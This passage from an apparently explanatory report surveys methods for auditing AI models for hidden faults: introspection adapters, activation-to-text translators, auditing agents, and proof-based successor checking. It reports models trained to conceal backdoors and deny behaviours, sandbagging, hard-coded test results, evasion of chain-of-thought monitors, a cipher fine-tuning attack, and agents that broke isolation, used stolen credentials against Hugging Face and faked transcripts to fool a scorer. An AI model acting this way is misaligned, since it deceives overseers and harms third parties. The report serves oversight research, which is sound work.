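The method could not find triggers. When the team trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, the adapters got none of 100 right on any of the five models tested. The team suspects that naming the code is a harder kind of problem. A network can recognise a code without being able to produce it, just as a website can check a password without storing it. If that is right, a model might truthfully report that it has a hidden behaviour but be unable to say what triggers it.

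### One adapter for many hidden behaviours

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a much wider range of behaviours. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The researchers built 682 versions of the model, most of them with a single planted behaviour. Some mentioned tidal pools at every opportunity, some played down fire risks, and others introduced errors when a user asked them to correct spelling. For their main adapter, the researchers used the 598 models in six of the eight categories of behaviour.

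The adapter's training had two stages. First, it learned to make each model describe its planted behaviour in the first person. Then it produced reports on models kept out of the first stage, and another AI model scored each report against the known answer. Further training made accurate reports more likely and inaccurate ones less likely. The second stage was meant to stop the adapter from inventing plausible behaviours.

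The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that other researchers had trained to behave in a harmful or worrying way and to deny it. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described their behaviour correctly at least once, though each gave many answers and most of those could have been wrong. Shenoy and colleagues also gave the adapter to an AI agent that investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right 59 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent with the next best tool. Neither the 50 out of 56 nor the 59 per cent is the chance that a single self-report is true.

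The reports also tended to miss the purpose behind a behaviour, which is mainly what an alignment audit is meant to find. One model had learned dozens of odd habits because it believed they would score well with the reward model, the program that rates answers during training. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52 habits, up from 2, but it never mentioned the aim that connected them.

False reports were common. Shenoy and colleagues tried an adapter on two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Some form of sandbagging was claimed in 33.0 per cent of their answers, but also in 15.8 per cent of answers from models that did not sandbag. If one model in ten sandbags and these rates hold generally, a single answer claiming sandbagging would raise the probability that the model sandbags from 10 to 19 per cent, and a single answer that didn't would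 lower it to 8 per cent. The real rates could be quite different, since there were only two sandbagging models and the comparison models all had other faults.

Every model used to train the adapter had a behaviour to report, so "nothing unusual" was never the right answer. When the team attached the adapter to the original Llama model, the adapted model often reported behaviours from the adapter's training examples that the original did not have. A certificate of alignment is a report that there is nothing to find, and the adapter was never trained to produce one.

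The adapter's reports also depend on the mix of examples. When the examples included 100 models that played harmless roles, such as a safety-conscious doctor, adapters described harmful behaviours correctly in 25.6 per cent of answers, compared with 40.5 per cent without them. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the harmless examples made the adapter more likely to report harmless behaviour.

One experiment came closer to a self-audit because it tested whether a model could report behaviour it already had before the adapter was trained. In two cases, the team started from a model that concealed a planted behaviour and trained an adapter on variants of that model, without mentioning the behaviour in training. The model then described the behaviour in 8 and 10 per cent of answers, but never did so without an adapter. When the behaviour was added only after the adapter had been trained, the figures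 were 22 and 26 per cent. A model can therefore report some behaviour it started with, though much less often than behaviour added later.

The adapters seem to bring out information that the models already contain. On a smaller model, adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that this is introspection in Binder's sense, which would require comparing the model with another trained on the same examples.

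### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) take the reporting away from the model altogether. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, and in an NLA the compressed form is ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use three copies of the model they want to study:

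1. The target is an unaltered copy. It processes some text, and the researchers record its activation at one layer and one token, a list of numbers h.
2. The verbaliser is a copy trained to receive h and write a short description, z.
3. The reconstructor is a shortened copy trained to read z and produce a list of numbers ĥ that is as close as possible to h.

The researchers train the verbaliser and reconstructor together to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. A description that leaves out important information should make h harder to reconstruct, so the training rewards informative descriptions without anyone having to know what the activation means. Untrained copies write nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first train them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text the target was reading.

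The score compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means no improvement on that guess, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require z to make sense to people, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could have developed a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the plain meaning of the descriptions.

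### What the translations revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA translations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, as if it had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

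In another case, the model used a calculator tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The translations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method of tracing its computation supported this. Deception appeared in the translations only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers thought the model had noticed the conflict rather than planned to deceive.

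The finding most relevant to certification was that Opus 4.6 often seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good behaviour says less about what it will do in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the rates at which translations indicated such awareness:

- 16 per cent in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while writing code, although it never mentioned being tested;
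- 26 per cent on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark;
- less than 1 per cent in ordinary conversations with users.

Nobody can check directly what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect the belief. They rewrote test questions to look more realistic, and they pushed the model's activations towards or away from those associated with testing. The rate at which the translations indicated awareness of being tested generally moved in the expected direction. This rate is only a rough measure, though. In one test, which tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the translations indicated awareness less often than the model's own words did.

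Anthropic also tested an AI auditor on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been deliberately given the same secret aim of pleasing the reward model. Without seeing the training data, the auditor identified the aim in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3 per cent with other tools.

### How often the translations are true

Researchers can find some errors by comparing a translation with the text that the target model was reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64 per cent of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the text's theme were true, compared with 28 per cent of its claims about particular people or things and 24 per cent of its claims about details. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for repeated themes and confirm them by other means. Researchers cannot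 check claims about the model's beliefs or intentions against the text.

The same critique tested whether good reconstruction guarantees true descriptions. The experiment used two NLAs trained on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, one of which started from deliberately false summaries written by Claude. By the end of training, that NLA scored 0.68 for reconstruction, almost as high as the ordinary one's 0.70, but 99.3 per cent of its claims were false. The ordinary NLA also became less accurate during training, with its share of true claims falling from 21 per cent to 7.6 per cent. The false descriptions usually still quoted the last word correctly and had some connection with the theme, which may be enough for the reconstructor. Larger NLAs do better, as the Opus 4.6 figures show, but the experiment undermines the idea that reconstruction by itself keeps the translator's descriptions true.

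It is also unclear how much NLAs help with behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on NLAs, gave Claude Opus 4.8 descriptions of unexpected behaviour and asked it to predict which edits to the prompt would change it. Adding NLA translations did not improve its predictions. The translations usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected the two in only 0.6 per cent of cases where the edit mattered. Planted behaviours are easier to spot because they often put an unrelated concept into the activations, such as reward models in a conversation about omelettes. In natural cases, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Opus could guess the causes in four published NLA case studies, including the language switching, from a description of the behaviour alone.

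### Reports the model does not choose

The AuditBench models denied their trained behaviour under direct questioning, but most of them described it at least once when researchers attached an adapter, which changed the weights of the system that was answering. With an NLA, a trained copy of the target describes the target's activations, so the target itself does not answer. Both methods can get information from a strategic model because they remove some or all of its control over the answer. A voluntary certificate comes from the unaltered model, which can say whatever will get it approved, so a strategic model's denial carries no information.

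Overseers then have to trust how the reporter was trained. The effect of the harmless role-playing models shows that the choice of examples can shift what an adapter reports, so a system under suspicion should not choose them. An NLA's verbaliser also starts as a copy of the model under suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it may report honestly even when that model would not, because its training rewards it for describing the activation fully. That is plausible, but if an almost entirely false translator can score nearly as well as an ordinary one, a copy inclined to leave something out might lower its score very little by doing so. Nobody has yet tested this on a model that was trying to evade translation.

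De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, make the reporter's output easier to check. Instead of describing an activation, their trained copy writes a passage intended to produce a similar one in the original model. Anyone can run the original on the passage and measure the similarity, so the check does not require trusting the copy. People still have to work out what the passages have in common. When the team applied the method to planted backdoors, 69 per cent of the passages named the trigger if it was an ordinary word such as "violin", but none did if it was a three-digit code.

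## Audits carried out by other models and by people

Overseers who do not trust a system's verdict on itself can examine it themselves or have another model do so. Searching the weights for misalignment is no easier for a different auditor. An AI auditor may also be misaligned, so it would need its own auditor, which starts a regress of supervisors. But a different auditor may not share the system's faults or have a reason to hide them. How much it helps depends on how independent it is of the system.

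### Three kinds of independence

An auditor can differ from the system it examines in its weights, its training or its interests.

Using an auditor with different weights from the model it audits protects against faults specific to that model. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in a medical assistant that makes it approve any document containing a certain phrase. If the phrase turned up in the audit file, a copy of the assistant would approve the file, but a model with different weights probably would not.

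Using an auditing model that was trained differently protects against faults that come from data or rewards. Different weights alone are not enough, because a second model trained on the same rewards as the assistant that mistook pleasing patients for good care would probably make the same mistake.

An auditor is less likely to find a fault and hide it if its interests differ from those of the model it audits. A model's interests here are whatever its goals, if it has any, would lead it to favour. Models from rival companies could have different weights and training and still both favour less human oversight. Human auditors have interests too, such as a consultant's hope that the company will hire them again.

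A second copy of the system is not an independent auditor, because its weights are identical and it has any goal the overseers would object to in the original. The copies' interests could diverge if each had only the goal of keeping itself running, but overseers could not count on that. The copy may still return a different verdict, because a model's output is partly random.

The chance that two auditors, A and B, both miss a misaligned system is

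P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses)

Suppose two auditors each miss 20 per cent of misaligned systems. If their errors are independent, both miss the same system in 4 per cent of cases. If the second auditor is a copy of the first and misses 90 per cent of the systems the first missed, that figure rises to 18 per cent, so the second audit adds very little.

### Searching for a hidden objective

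In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model the secret aim of getting high scores from its reward model and trained it to conceal this. Four teams with different levels of access then tried to find out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this result with another 2025 study, in which auditors who could see only the models' outputs failed to identify which models were deliberately underperforming on tests.

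Exercises like these are hard to repeat because they need skilled people who do not yet know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to audit versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The auditor and target therefore differed in both weights and training. The team chose 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of training it into the model with two ways of training the model to deny it. This produced the 56 models that Shenoy and colleagues used to test their adapters. The agent investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

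| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A tool that has the model continue plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| A tool that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A tool that writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts of standard test conversations | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

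The three best tools let the agent investigate a model without depending on its ordinary replies. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When a tool had this model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.

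All three tools used a helper model to write a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation in this form, the agent never used it.

Interpretability tools helped the agent audit some models. One version of Llama was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. The agent noticed this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, but in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. On the models trained more thoroughly to deny their behaviour, however, the agent did slightly worse on average with interpretability tools than without them.

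The agent sometimes had the evidence but drew no conclusion from it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Tools could also mislead the agent. Models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions.

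The way a fault got into the model affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group future models will resemble. Their figures also can't be used to calculate how reliable a certificate would be, because every model had a fault and the agent never had the option of passing a model.

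### When a model will not explain itself

An interpretability tool can look useful in a test when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate what a tool reveals from what the model discloses when asked. They trained 720 versions of a small model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, to answer yes or no when given ten facts about a case. Some versions decided whether to buy a car, for example, and others whether to break a safety policy. Each followed a hidden rule based on one to four of those facts, such as whether oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

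A third of the models also learned to explain their answers truthfully. Another third learned to give a confident false explanation that cited unrelated facts, and the rest had no training in explanation. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, saw a model's answers in ten cases, along with the output of at most one tool, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. Another model used that rule to predict the audited model's answers in 90 new cases. The table gives the share it predicted correctly. Guessing would get about half right.

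| What the auditor saw besides the ten answers | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

The model's own explanation was the most useful evidence when it was true, but a false explanation made the auditor worse at working out which facts mattered than having no explanation. Overseers of a real system would not know whether its explanation was true.

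Relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, helped in all three columns. Most other interpretability tools made little difference. Zhong and colleagues traced this difference to what the tools measure. With relevance patching, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation in the scores. The figure was 2 per cent for the logit lens, which converts a network's activity at an intermediate layer into likely output words. Its scores depended mainly on which fact was being tested. An auditor using such a tool might learn that a model represents the level of oversight, which any competent model would, without learning whether oversight affects what the model does.

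The paper also proves a limit on how much any tool can help an auditor predict the model's next answer. Let I be the information, in nats, that the tool's output gives about that answer beyond what the auditor can already infer from the case, the earlier answers and the model's explanation. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2). If the explanation already gives the complete rule, I is zero and no tool can improve the auditor's predictions.

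Even in this simple setting, the audits often failed. When a rule used four facts and the model had no training in explanation, the best tool correctly predicted only 60.8 per cent of new answers. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI research agent try to improve the auditor. The agent tested 78 variants in about 25 hours and improved on relevance patching by one or two percentage points.

### Telling harmful models from harmless ones

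To certify a model, an auditor must also be able to recognise when nothing is wrong with it. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested this in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, which looks at fine-tuning services that let customers train a company's model further on their own data. A malicious customer can use these services to remove the model's safeguards with training examples that look harmless individually.

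Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to audit fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT models. Eight had undergone known attacks and five had ordinary training. The auditor could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run tests. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers audited each model 20 times with each set of tools and set the threshold for flagging a model so that at most 1 per cent of the audits of ordinary models were false alarms.

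| What the auditor could do | Audits of attacked models that raised a flag |
|---|---|
| Question the models | 1.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| Do both | 20.3% |
| Do both and run tests tailored to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| Use every tool | 56.2% |

Questioning the models achieved almost nothing by itself because the auditor did not know what to ask. In one attack, the model learned a cipher from its training data and gave harmful answers only to questions written in that cipher. After reading three training examples, the auditor worked out the cipher and used it to send a harmful question to both the original and the fine-tuned model. The original model could not understand the question, but the fine-tuned one answered it.

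If one fine-tuned model in ten is malicious and the auditor has every tool, a flag at these rates raises the chance that a model is malicious from 10 to 86 per cent, while a pass lowers it only to 4.7 per cent. The 86 per cent figure is uncertain because the 1 per cent false-alarm rate rests on a single flagged audit of an ordinary model. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the detection rate with every tool fell to 6.2 per cent.

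Some of the high scores for ordinary models had a basis in the models' behaviour. A model trained on Kashmiri text, for instance, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were of little use. Whether that is a false alarm depends on the auditor's standard. A skilled enough auditor can also talk a harmless model into bad behaviour, so a stricter search may flag more models without finding more malicious ones.

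The study also measured how much extra copies of an auditor help. Scores for the same model varied from one audit to the next, partly because an auditor may fixate on particular examples. The team therefore ran ten audits with Claude Sonnet 4 and had another copy read the reports, investigate further if necessary and give the final score. When the auditors could only read the training data and question the models, this raised the detection rate without false alarms from 5.6 to 49.4 per cent. Copies can evidently correct one another's random errors, but they would help less with a fault that none of them can see. The attack with the lowest detection rate used training data consisting only of number sequences written by a misaligned model, and nothing in the sequences revealed the attack.

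As in Bulut's study, the auditors could compare the changed model with its original, which Egler and colleagues assumed was harmless.

### Comparing a model with its peers

An auditor who has no trusted earlier version of a model can compare it with models from other developers. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, built a shared dictionary of features from four models and used it to reconstruct the activations of a fifth. They subtracted each reconstruction from the original activation and looked for features in the remainder, which contains whatever the dictionary could not account for.

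To test the method, the researchers planted three odd objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in each of two models. In all six runs, the top-ranked feature in the remainder was the planted objective. Two existing methods failed to find it when tried on one of the models.

In Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, the method also found features in the remainder that Wu and Che had not planted. They were features for emergency powers, suspending news media during unrest and putting public order before individual rights. Strengthening or weakening them changed how often the model framed political questions in terms of law and order, but did not change its answers on unrelated subjects.

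This approach can show that a model differs from its peers, but people still have to decide whether the difference is a fault. It also depends on the models having different training. If developers had trained all five with similar data and rewards, a fault they shared would go into the shared dictionary and leave little trace in the remainder.

### Whether planted faults are easier to find

Apart from the Qwen result, all these audits looked for faults that researchers had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make auditing look easier than it is. Training a model on one narrow subject changes a small and readable part of its activations, whereas a fault that developed throughout training might be spread more widely. The method of planting also mattered in their results, where models trained on documents describing their behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on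 examples of it.

Planting a fault can also damage a model in ways that make the fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, used a gentler method to retrain 80 of the Pando models with the same hidden rules. The originals had learned to produce a single word, yes or no, and had lost some of their general ability, scoring about 14 per cent below the unaltered Gemma on a test of conversation. The more general ability a model regained through retraining, the more the logit lens tended to improve at recovering its rule.

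Wang and colleagues planted biases in a model that answered medical questions. One made it choose lower doses for Asian patients, another made it favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in women, and a third made it choose more aggressive treatment for young patients. An AI agent audited all 163 trained versions that had acquired a bias. An interpretability tool revealed more about the racial bias in versions that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in versions that were better at conversation. These are correlations, and they point in opposite directions, so nobody can correct published success rates by subtracting a fixed amount.

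When the agent could only question the model, the best predictor of success was how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. A natural fault that a model never mentions in its reasoning could therefore be much harder to find than these biases were.

Researchers can make planted faults somewhat more realistic. Wang and colleagues recommend moving the weights part of the way back to where they started:

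W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

Here W₀ is the original model, W₁ is the model with the planted fault, and q is between 0 and 1. With q = 0.8, a model with a planted age bias was as biased as before but had recovered some of its medical accuracy. The planted fault therefore comes with less accidental damage for an auditor to notice or be misled by.

### What developers do before release

Developers now audit models before their own staff use them, as well as before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show that Astra is aligned.

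Much of this checking relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could underperform on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, even a fully independent auditor that reads a chain of thought relies partly on text written by the system it examines. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

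The evidence in the overview does not include Astra's own verdict on its alignment. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to a self-audit because a trained copy of the model translated the model's activations into text, but researchers interpreted the translations and looked for other evidence. In another case, a model assessed the conduct of its own copies, and outside investigators recorded how well it performed.

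### An investigation that relied on AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, many of which turned out to be impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

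Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They had more than 70,000 messages and files to work through, along with about 1,300 transcripts that often ran to many millions of tokens each (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). This was too much for three people to read in the time, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages.

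Sol was a poor choice by all three tests of independence. Copies of it had taken part in the attack, so the auditor and the suspect sometimes had identical weights. The same company had trained both models. During the incident, copies of these models had also acted in one another's interests. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group.

Wijk and colleagues call their analysis agents "often-unreliable". One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and labelled it as something innocuous. The analysis agent's account did not make clear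 that this was deceptive. The investigators had another agent review the episode, but it made the error worse by suggesting that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it.

The investigators never caught Sol lying about what it had read, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. It is also unclear how much the lack of independence contributed to Sol's errors. Wijk and colleagues had previously found AI agents unreliable at this kind of work, and a model from another company might have made many of the same mistakes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from its own work, even though two of the six lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The investigators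 think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI.

People could check some of the results by sampling. To find out whether the transcripts covered most of the agents involved, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the main message board. They also checked a method for reconstructing the times of events against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. Summaries of an agent's motives, the kind of judgement that makes up most of an alignment audit, were much harder to check because a short extract made little sense without the many pages around it.

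The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked actions, though all those the investigators found were small and obvious experiments.

### Who decides what auditors see

The METR and Redwood team took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's inquiry, its planned fixes or the agents' later break-in to its systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

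The investigators' interests were not wholly separate from OpenAI's either. METR needs good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log every incident in which agents clearly act against the intentions of their developers or users, and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth. This would be more regular than the arrangement in the Hugging Face case, where outsiders saw the transcripts because OpenAI chose to invite them. METR's list of such incidents already includes dozens from all the major companies.

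## Verification passed from one generation of systems to the next

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. Each system could therefore also certify its successor (any later system that it builds, trains, modifies or approves) or examine the system it replaces.

### Checking forward and checking back

In forward checking, an earlier system that people have reason to trust examines a later one. Engineers might verify a small medical assistant by hand and have it audit a larger one, which then audits the next. The trust comes from the first step, where people can do the most checking themselves, and every later audit has to preserve it. This requires a weaker system to judge a stronger one. A proof checker can do this, but the task is much harder if the verdict depends on understanding everything the stronger system does.

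Small chances of error compound with each handover. Suppose people are 90 per cent sure that the first system is aligned, and an aligned system's approval of its successor is right 98 per cent of the time. After ten handovers, the chance that every system in the line is aligned is 0.9 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 74 per cent. People would need fresh evidence along the way to keep their confidence from falling.

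In backward checking, a later and more capable system examines its predecessor. The later system may well be able to do this, but people then have to trust the newest system, which they know least about. The predecessor may also have helped to train its examiner. If an earlier assistant had learned to please patients and then graded its successor's training answers, the successor might see nothing wrong with pleasing patients. Backward checking is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the later system reports a backdoor and names the trigger, people can test it. They should then re-examine everything the earlier system approved, including the system that found the backdoor.

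### An agent that acts only on proof

The strictest kind of forward checking requires a system to prove that its successor is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this requirement in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Properties "tile" if a system that has them passes them on unchanged whenever it modifies itself or builds a successor.

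Suppose an agent performs an action only after proving, in some theory T, that the action is safe. It is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. It can't list the successor's actions in advance, since a successor worth building will find actions that its predecessor would not. *Vingean reflection* compares this to the position of Deep Blue's programmers. They could not predict the chess computer's moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched for moves and had good reason to believe it was trying to win. The agent would like to reason about its successor in a similarly general way:

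1. The successor will perform an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. So if the successor performs an action, T proves that the action is safe.
3. Therefore the action is safe.

The third step assumes that if T proves an action safe, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this implication for a given action only if it already proves that action safe. Before building the successor, the agent would therefore have to prove separately that each action the successor might take is safe.

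*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own theory. When the assistant reports a proof, the machine cannot rely on the report. It has to check every line of the proof itself, even though it can predict the result. This is practical for a single proof. But a successor may run for years in situations its predecessor never sees, and the predecessor has to decide whether to trust it before the proofs it will rely on exist.

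The obvious repair is to give the predecessor a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. T₁ consists of T₀ and the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, and T₂ adds the same principle about T₁. Three generations could then work like this:

| Generation | Acts on proofs in | Strongest theory it can trust in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| First | T₂ | T₁ |
| Second | T₁ | T₀ |
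| Third | T₀ | Something weaker than T₀ |

Each handover moves down one level, so each successor can prove less than the system before it, even though successors are supposed to become more capable. For example, T₂ proves that T₁ is consistent, but T₁ does not. If the safety of some action depended on that fact, a first generation using T₂ could perform the action, but a second generation using T₁ could not. The designers would also have to choose the number of generations at the outset, since a line of a hundred would have to start from T₉₉.

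### What the later repairs give up

One way to avoid the obstacle is never to replace the part that checks proofs. *A simple model of the loebstacle* describes a suggester-verifier architecture, in which one component proposes actions and another allows only those with a valid proof. If people have justified the verifier from outside and kept it fixed, the suggester can change any number of times. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* similarly proposes requiring a proof for every modification that a self-rewriting program makes. A system with a fixed verifier cannot improve its own standards of proof, and people still have to define "safe".

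MIRI researchers wanted a more general answer. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares that calls reasoning about the reliability of a more intelligent successor "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge argued that people cannot predict in detail what a mind much smarter than their own would do.

Too much trust in a successor is also dangerous. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe the procrastination paradox in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Suppose a button has to be pressed once, on any day, and a new agent takes over each morning. Each agent may leave the job to the next if it can prove that the button will still get pressed. If today's agent fully trusts tomorrow's, it can reason that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or prove that a later one will. It concludes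 that the button will get pressed either way, so it leaves the job. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, and no agent ever presses the button. In their model, the simple approaches either allowed this mistake or ran into the Löbian obstacle.

Weaver's own repair replaces truth with "assertibility", where a statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. Weaver's system proves that all its theorems are assertible, and its designers can license it to act on assertible statements. This helps when, for example, the machine has proved that either A is true or it can prove A. Both possibilities ought to justify acting on A, but the machine can't conclude A. It can conclude that A is assertible, because in Weaver's system that follows from each possibility. However, the system has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". The assurance that no false statement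 of arithmetic is assertible comes from Weaver's proof, which assumes that the underlying theory is sound.

Other proposals change the account of belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences, and offers two replacements that avoid the problem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers an estimator that revises its estimates in response to arguments that fall short of proof. Such an estimator might revise an estimate on learning that a good argument exists, without seeing the argument, and Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this. But according to the paper, nobody can properly investigate the idea without a clearer picture of how the estimator would work.

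Abram Demski, who has worked on tiling for years, lost interest in the proof-based approach and now looks for probabilistic results. In *Seeking collaborators*, he mentions a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction. Probabilistic results depend on how well an agent can foresee its successor's choices. According to the research note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an error in this foresight carries over to the final guarantee without growing. If an agent misjudges the value of its later choices by up to ε, a self-modification it should reject may look up to ε better than leaving itself unchanged. Ruling out such modifications would require the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for every modification it might consider. In 2024, Demski thought the theory was still far from offering concrete advice.

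Developers of self-improving systems have stopped requiring proof. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that its practical descendants, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, test changes on benchmarks instead. Löb's theorem does not prevent testing, but a successor can inherit a fault that the tests do not cover, and sometimes the fault cannot be found in the materials used to build the successor either.

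### A fault that is not in the source code

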